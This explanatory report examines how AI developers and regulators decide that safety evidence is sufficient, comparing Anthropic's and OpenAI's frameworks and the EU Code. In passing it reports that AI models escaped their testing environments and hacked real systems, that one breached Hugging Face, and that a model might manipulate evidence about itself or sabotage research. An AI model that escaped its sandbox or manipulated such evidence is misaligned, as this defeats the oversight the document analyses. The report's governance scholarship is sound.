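# Who Decides When Evidence of AI Safety Is Sufficient, and How

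## What it means for safety evidence to be enough

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test them before training them further or releasing them. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also test the safeguards (filters, monitoring and security measures) that limit what people can do with a model. No set of tests covers everything a model might do, so a person or a body must judge whether the evidence is enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power have written rules for this judgement. In AI such rules date only from 2023, and the companies that build the models wrote most of them.

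Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the judgement in the autumn of 2026. It could release its new models, restrict them or keep testing. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company paused general release because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while testing continued. A further delay concerned a model that did not yet exist. As Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. (CyberScoop attaches the six weeks to the release instead.)

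### Four questions in one decision

Deciding whether safety evidence is enough involves four questions: what the developer claims, how strong the evidence must be, when testing may stop, and who has the power to approve.

The developer claims that the evidence is enough to justify a decision to proceed. This is a sufficiency claim, and it is narrower than "the model is safe". Evidence that justifies letting monitored employees use a model may fall far short of justifying public release. A sufficiency claim also allows for some remaining risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce risks to precisely zero, though the right choices can make them "very small". Risk managers use the term residual risk for the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Because the claim is about residual risk, a weak safeguard,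 such as a poor classifier, can delay a model even when the developer has measured its abilities thoroughly.

Nobody can check whether a risk is "very small" without a figure, or at least a description, of what that means. The acceptance criterion is the condition the evidence must meet before a system may be developed further, released or used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two numerical examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use descriptions of dangerous abilities as their criteria instead. Ziosi and colleagues object that an ability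 is only a proxy for risk, since it leaves out how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The stopping rule determines when testing may end, and ideally the developer fixes it before seeing the results. Suppose a test catches an unsafe model four times in five, and a team reruns it on the same unchanged model until the model passes. If the runs are independent, the model has about a 67% chance of passing within five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). Someone who sees only the pass will wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Anthropic's rule for ending its pretraining delay is loose. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if safety progress does not satisfy it by January. The possible extension guards against haste, but the rule doesn't specify which finding would count as satisfactory.

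For now, it is mostly developers who decide whether the evidence that their AI is safe is sufficient. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not individual companies. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticises AI practice because the developer chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question decides which risks society should tolerate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, concedes part of this in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which holds that settling the acceptable trade-off between risk and benefit requires public debate and suitable governance. Anthropic has given outside evaluators what CyberScoop describes as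 "employee-like access", which lets them examine the evidence but does not give them a veto.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

The decision-maker can accept an unsafe system or hold back a safe one, and the costs fall on different people.

When a developer accepts an unsafe system, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital that an attacker shuts down. Courts can make the developer pay for some of that harm. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that an AI company should be liable for the damage it does if it has not taken reasonable care. Under that rule, the victims bear the loss if the developer took reasonable care and was still wrong. The damage may also be more than a developer can pay for. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines a catastrophic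 risk as one that could cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which is more than the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its stock market flotation, the largest on record. Mowshowitz wants to keep liability but doubts that it is enough on its own.

When a developer holds back a safe system, it loses revenue and perhaps its lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The public also loses, because useful things arrive later. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The developer feels its own loss quickly and directly, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on others, so it has a reason to lean towards release. That incentive is not always equally strong. ABC News reports that Anthropic's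 shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

Holding a model back for more testing also carries some risk. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Yet the decision to keep testing often gets less scrutiny than the decision to release. Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve public release.

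### Who has to prove what

Safety evidence is often inconclusive. When it is, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, because the other side wins by default. An inconclusive test leads to release if an objector must show danger, but to more work or no release if the developer must show safety.

Most writers on AI risk who address the burden of proof place it on the developer. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) says developers must establish that their technology is safe, both at deployment and throughout its working life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a legal reason, taken from Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand sought to reopen the *Nuclear Tests* case. Where damage may be irreversible, the party creating the threat should carry the burden because it often holds most of the information about that threat. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a procedure in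 which a regulator sets risk thresholds and the developer presents evidence that its activities keep risk below them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar division of responsibility.

Tests for dangerous abilities do not fit this position well. *Taking control* (2023) argues that company policies built on such tests reverse the burden, because they let development continue until danger appears. This criticism applies best while testers have found nothing alarming. As the Frontier Model Forum describes current practice, once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, the developer must judge whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides when the burden shifts to the developer.

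The stricter rule also has a problem, because AI experts do not know how to show affirmatively that an advanced system is safe, as *Taking control* acknowledges. A regulator who demanded such proof today might in effect be banning the most capable systems. Some people would welcome that result, but they should argue for it openly as a ban.

### What a second test adds

A count of passed tests cannot settle whether the evidence of a model's safety is enough. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test are unsafe, and that a test catches 80% of unsafe models and never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are unsafe, and the test misses 20 of them. All 900 safe models also pass, so the chance that a model that passes is unsafe is 20/920, or about 2.2%.

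Now give the 920 a second test, equally good and independent of the first. It catches 16 of the remaining 20 unsafe models. Four are left among 904, about 0.4%. In general, if *p* is the share of unsafe models at the start and *m* is the share of unsafe models that each test misses, then after *n* independent passes

P(unsafe) = *p m*ⁿ / (*p m*ⁿ + 1 − *p*).

This result depends on the two tests being independent. If the second test misses exactly the models the first missed, passing both leaves the chance at 2.2%. The tests can also overlap only partly in what they miss. Suppose each test still catches 80% of unsafe models, but one unsafe model in ten has a flaw that no test of this type can find.

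| Tests passed | Independent tests | Partly shared blind spot | Fully shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

With the partly shared blind spot, the chance never falls below about 1.1%, however many tests the model passes.

Shared blind spots are a practical worry in AI testing. Testers have to use prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. If every test relies on the same weak elicitation, they will all underestimate the same models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin that accounts for this and other uncertainties, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out.

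The starting figure of 10% matters as much as the tests do. If it were 50%, one pass would leave a 17% chance that the model is unsafe, and two independent passes would leave 3.8%. Nobody has a reliable starting figure for frontier models. Nuclear engineers can often work from past failure rates of components, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers rely more on qualitative estimates and expert opinion. The 80% is no easier to establish, because measuring it would require a collection of models already known to be unsafe.

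Whether to run another test also depends on the resources it takes. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives 100 points for a successful deployment, −150 for a failure after launch and 0 for halting. In its standard conditions, it deducts between 0 and 60 points for inspecting the safety evidence. If we apply these scores to the example above and assume that every unsafe model fails after launch, releasing without a test earns 75 points on average. Testing first, and halting if the test finds a problem, earns 87 before the deduction for testing. The first test therefore adds 12 points, so it is worth running if the deduction is 10 points but not if it is 30. After a pass, a second independent test adds only about 2.6 points before its own deduction.

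If a failure loses 15,000 points instead of 150, the chance that the model is unsafe must be below about 0.7% for release to be worthwhile, rather than below 40%. One pass leaves that chance at 2.2%, which was low enough under the original payoffs but is now too high. Two independent passes are enough, and after the first, the second test is worth running if the delay loses no more than about 33 points. If the tests share even part of their blind spot, no number of passes is enough, and the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

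The trade-offs in real decisions are harder to measure. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical, highly uncertain settings and to harms that nobody can quantify. People also disagree about how much a given delay improves safety. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small without halting development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement, and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. If Lifland is right, six weeks is a very small part of the time needed.

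### Written rules in AI and elsewhere

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks are meant to keep risk at an acceptable level, but as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* noted in 2024, no universal standard defines that level, so each developer chooses its own.

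Rail, medical devices and software are useful comparisons because people in these fields have long had to write down what counts as enough. European transport rules can require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Medical device manufacturers have an international standard for managing risk, ISO 14971. Software assessors count failures in testing and examine how a team built the program. The Frontier Model Forum describes the limits of these comparisons. Other industries usually know what their product is for, while a frontier model is a general-purpose technology. Safety rules in fields such as aviation deal mainly with accidents, but AI developers must also plan for deliberate misuse. Attackers look for failures that testers missed, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack.

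## What developers' frameworks count as enough, and who signs

The leading developers write their acceptance criteria mostly in words. The standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is under control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A company governance body must find that case adequate before general release.

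At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive takes part in the final decision or makes it alone.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Standard | A "strong argument", recommended to the whole industry; for its own models, an account of why the benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Maximum probability of harm | None | None |
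| Who drafts | Internal experts | Staff, who compile reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Who advises | Internal reviewers and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone the chief executive names |
| Who can stop it | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role in the case | Board, which may reverse a decision |

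### What the standards require

Anthropic pairs each kind of dangerous ability with an argument that a developer should be able to make. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon, its developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the product or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). If a model could sabotage the work of people who rely on it, the developer should argue that sabotage will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later catastrophe. At first, that argument can rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As models improve, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, limits on access and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

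Anthropic does not define "strong" or list tests that would be enough, and it admits that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. It would prefer to solve this by having third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

These arguments are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promises about its own models are weaker. It will keep its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, and it will publish its view of whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. A company could keep the second promise for a model it considered dangerous, as long as it thought the benefits were larger.

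OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous ability in its models. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

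These figures define how bad an outcome must be before the framework applies, but don't limit how likely it may be. Two managers could both sign a statement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even if one puts the yearly chance of a severe attack at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. Aviation's figure of one failure in a billion flight-hours leaves much less room for approvals based on such different estimates.

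Developers attach numbers to some abilities. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a model that produces a new generation of models in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In its example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms together) by 9, so fitting two years' progress into one would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9). The companies use different baselines, so one threshold can't be converted directly into the other. Neither number measures how much risk a model above the threshold would pose.

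*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the standard "sufficiently minimize" sets no level of assurance and could apply to any dangerous ability at any level. The thresholds can be just as loose. OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that help "novice" actors create known threats, which, according to the critique, could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI also lets staff address each route to harm by establishing "one or more" of several claims, so a single claim about good behaviour might be enough for a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. This is dangerous, according to the critique, because a model could behave well in tests and cause harm only rarely in use.

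OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure its effectiveness and a threshold it must meet. A particular release may therefore have specific numbers even though the framework has none. But the framework does not require staff to set the thresholds before they see the results, so a team could choose one that its safeguard already meets.

### How OpenAI decides

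OpenAI's process begins with automated tests that have preset scores, called indicative thresholds. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, more evaluation or stronger safeguards.

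The framework does not limit how often the group can ask for more evidence and has no rule for when the evidence is complete. The group is supposed to keep its requests as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. This could discourage pointless tests, but it also puts some pressure on the group to stop early.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The leadership also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but the board doesn't have to approve a release, so one could happen before the directors object. The critique of the 2025 version predicts that neither the group nor the board would successfully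 oppose the leadership, though the written rules can't show whether that is right.

The rules also leave open who prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. The 2025 framework sets out the advisory group's duties in detail but does not guarantee a separate team to prepare the evidence.

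OpenAI applied these rules to a model called Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

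The 2025 framework has a strict-sounding rule for this case. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When it published the framework, the company had not written that standard, and it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra. (Before that warning, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

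OpenAI therefore had to decide what would be enough for Astra when it already had Astra and wanted to release it. The halt ends when OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards. However, the company acted publicly when it could not rule out danger, without waiting for proof, which is more cautious than its written standard strictly requires.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write the draft. They describe how a catastrophe could happen, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misaligned models on eight main claims. The central claims express probabilities in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model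 has severe, unnoticed misalignment across all its behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

Anthropic then asks staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The drafters can revise the report in response, but the criticism must also go to the people who decide, which makes it harder for the drafters to hide an objection. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted final report. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review might catch errors, but it is a poor independent check on whether Claude models are safe. Anthropic warns in the policy that future AI systems might manipulate the evidence about themselves.

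The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints about breaches, although staff can send complaints to someone else.

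After approving the report, the two officials send it, with their decision and the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Ordinarily, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the officials have made it.

The order changes when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the report, and both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve it. The argument is that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already impose similar risks. The extra check makes sense, because every developer could use its rivals' conduct to excuse its own. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role, and officials who present it as a minor consideration can approve the report themselves.

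Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions using existing assessments. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For some models that it uses only internally, the company reviews in the next Risk Report how it made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable, though staff may have been using the model for months by then.

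### From fixed levels to published reports

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, instead defined levels of ability and matched each one to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The acceptance criterion, whether the company had the listed safeguards, was easy to state.

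Anthropic loosened its rules in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer, a margin for how far a model could scale up before it became dangerous. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The company argued that predefined tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer with confidence.

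Those arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic had also found the precise rules hard to follow. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. An outsider could detect these lapses only because the original rules were specific.

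Despite these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply a threshold for AI that can do AI research. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

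Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0, which separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. The new version introduced regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which the company calls public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic still uses the term AI Safety Level for its present safeguards, but no longer for those that future models will need.

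### The dispute over the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that it found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid", and it could not say far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The second is that, it argues, one company cannot bind the others. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

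Critics reply that a binding promise has become discretionary, and the two texts support them on this point. Under version 2.2, inadequate safeguards were a reason not to train or deploy a dangerous model, while under version 3.4 they are one consideration that two officials weigh against the model's benefits. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But Anthropic judges whether those circumstances exist, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell.

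Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but argues that the earlier promise was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

That is a fair reading of the old policy, but the two policies still differ. Anthropic had to change a public document and explain why to escape the old promise, as it did in February 2026. Under the new policy, it can proceed with weak safeguards just by concluding that the benefits are large enough. The argument about competitors explains why a company might refuse to promise an unconditional pause, but not why it cannot state beforehand how strong the evidence for its own decisions must be.

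The threshold for automated AI research shows how the new policy works in practice. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a constant trend could well stay constant. This explanation is coherent, but Anthropic changed the definition twice in the same year that it met the threshold.

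Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market flotation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic believed its latest released model had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Acting on a forecast allows an earlier decision, because progress can be measured only after the research that produced it. But Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Without those details, outsiders can't check the forecast.

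METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Crossing this threshold does not trigger a pause under version 3.4. Anthropic instead plans to log and monitor all its critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its reports to outside review. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that using or stealing a model would not make even users backed by powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

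Anthropic nonetheless delayed its next model later that month. Its policy allows it to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, as it had spelled out in April. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, although he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. The delay is good evidence that a company with discretion can choose caution even when this puts it at some disadvantage, but that discretion also explains why Anthropic's rule for ending the delay is so loose.

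### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant to limit this discretion. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 4 of its safety and security chapter covers the acceptance of systemic risk, the Code's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

A developer that signs must define its acceptance criteria and justify them. For the main categories of risk, it must set measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. Its safety margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, for weak elicitation and for safeguards attackers get around.

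Under the Code, the developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. This rule is closer to Anthropic's 2023 promise than to its 2026 policy. The important gap is that the Code lets the developer choose what level of risk is acceptable, though the developer must justify its choice.

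OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet these requirements, and it is stricter in some ways than the 2025 framework. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, so a reader of the record can tell when the company should reconsider. As an example of its safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It does not give the size of the margin, so readers cannot tell how close to a threshold a model may come before the margin applies.

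OpenAI's framework has tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be true, but the Code lists harmful manipulation among the main risks that need tiers.

Astra poses another problem, because the highest cyber tier in the May 2026 document describes almost word for word the Critical ability that OpenAI found in Astra in September. A model at that level has no higher tier left to reach, so OpenAI would need to add one to satisfy the Code.

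Anthropic deals with legal definitions and requirements in separate compliance documents, so the lack of a fixed standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not in itself breach the Code.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

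The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but about half of what SaferAI looked for was missing even from the best examples.

Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept. Most also failed to specify the level of ability at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

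The scores measure written policies, and a company might test its models carefully despite a vague policy or ignore an excellent one. The percentages also depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, so a score of 35% does not mean that a framework is 35% safe. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second framework, so its scores may be out of date for both companies. The newer documents have changed little on risk tolerance, however, since neither company has added a maximum probability of catastrophe.

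## Capability tests and staff judgement

Developers have no maximum probability of catastrophe to apply, so they mostly ask the narrower question of whether a model is below a capability threshold. A finding that it is below the threshold is called a rule-out, and it means the developer does not need the safeguards tied to that threshold. Rule-outs used to rest mainly on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The best models of 2026 score so highly on many of these tests that developers increasingly rely on their own staff's judgement.

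### From test scores to a rule-out

A developer starts by turning the threshold into tasks. Nobody can safely test the whole process by which a model might help a novice make and use a known chemical or biological weapon, so Anthropic tests parts of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September, describes the model's abilities and risks. It covers two long tasks on acquiring a virus and a set of virology questions with images. In another task, the model designs DNA fragments that could get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order.

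Test scores also depend on elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can fail a test by refusing, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without that training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

The testers then compare the results with cut-offs. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on the long virus tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the image questions, the cut-off is the human experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. The model fell short on the DNA task, where it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Even "low concern" requires meeting them for all ten. However, Anthropic increasingly doubts that this task shows whether the DNA would work biologically. The company concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold.

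These tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A low score shows only that the model failed with these prompts, tools and time limits, and a user may later get better results with different ones. Before testers rule out an ability, they therefore need to leave a margin for what they failed to elicit. Anthropic's 2023 policy required testers to keep the sixfold buffer and use 1% of compute for elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the company dropped both requirements in October 2024. Testers then had to match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how far later research would raise the scores.

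### When to stop trying

Without a stopping rule, testers can stop early if they want to rule out a danger, or continue indefinitely if they want to find one. The September system card gives limits for individual tests. For a task on designing RNA sequences, the model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and one million tokens (small chunks of text). In a hacking test, it had five attempts at each of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one version, an automatic message told the model to keep trying if it stopped early. For a task on predicting which virus shells would assemble, Anthropic left the stopping point partly to the model by telling it to continue until it was confident that more work would not help.

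Fixed limits make models easier to compare, but they do not show that the effort was enough. If a model succeeds with probability *q* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one success, so the testers would probably see none. An attacker who made 59 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At 95% confidence, eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%.

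Outside testers may have to stop because time runs out. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one test required the model to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine learning project, and it found four. Anthropic writes in the system card that the test was severely short of time and that the result is a lower bound.

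Developers also keep improving models after initial training, so an earlier finding that a model lacks a capability can become outdated. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months' worth of later improvements. Its current policy sets intervals for Risk Reports, but neither that policy nor OpenAI's framework states how much elicitation is enough to rule out a capability.

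### The ASL-3 decision, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced that, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was above its threshold for weapons capabilities. It had not established that the model was above the threshold, but the policy then in force required an affirmative case that it was not, and staff could not make one. The model had continued to improve on weapons-related knowledge and tasks, and the evidence included a trial of how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say.

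Anthropic released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users with exemptions, rewards for people who find ways round the classifiers, and stronger security for the model's weights.

Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The company argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft by a few employees. That may be right, but a developer sets a poor precedent when it relaxes an acceptance criterion just before it has to meet it.

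In September 2026, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the weapons threshold and, as a precaution, it was treating its models as if they had. It also writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of staff time, but outsiders then learn less about how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed.

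### The Astra decision, August 2026

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Astra having Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had preliminary results from internal evaluations over the previous few days, along with expert assessments, but it published no scores and did not name the people who made the finding. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

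The company then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring all work in which Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

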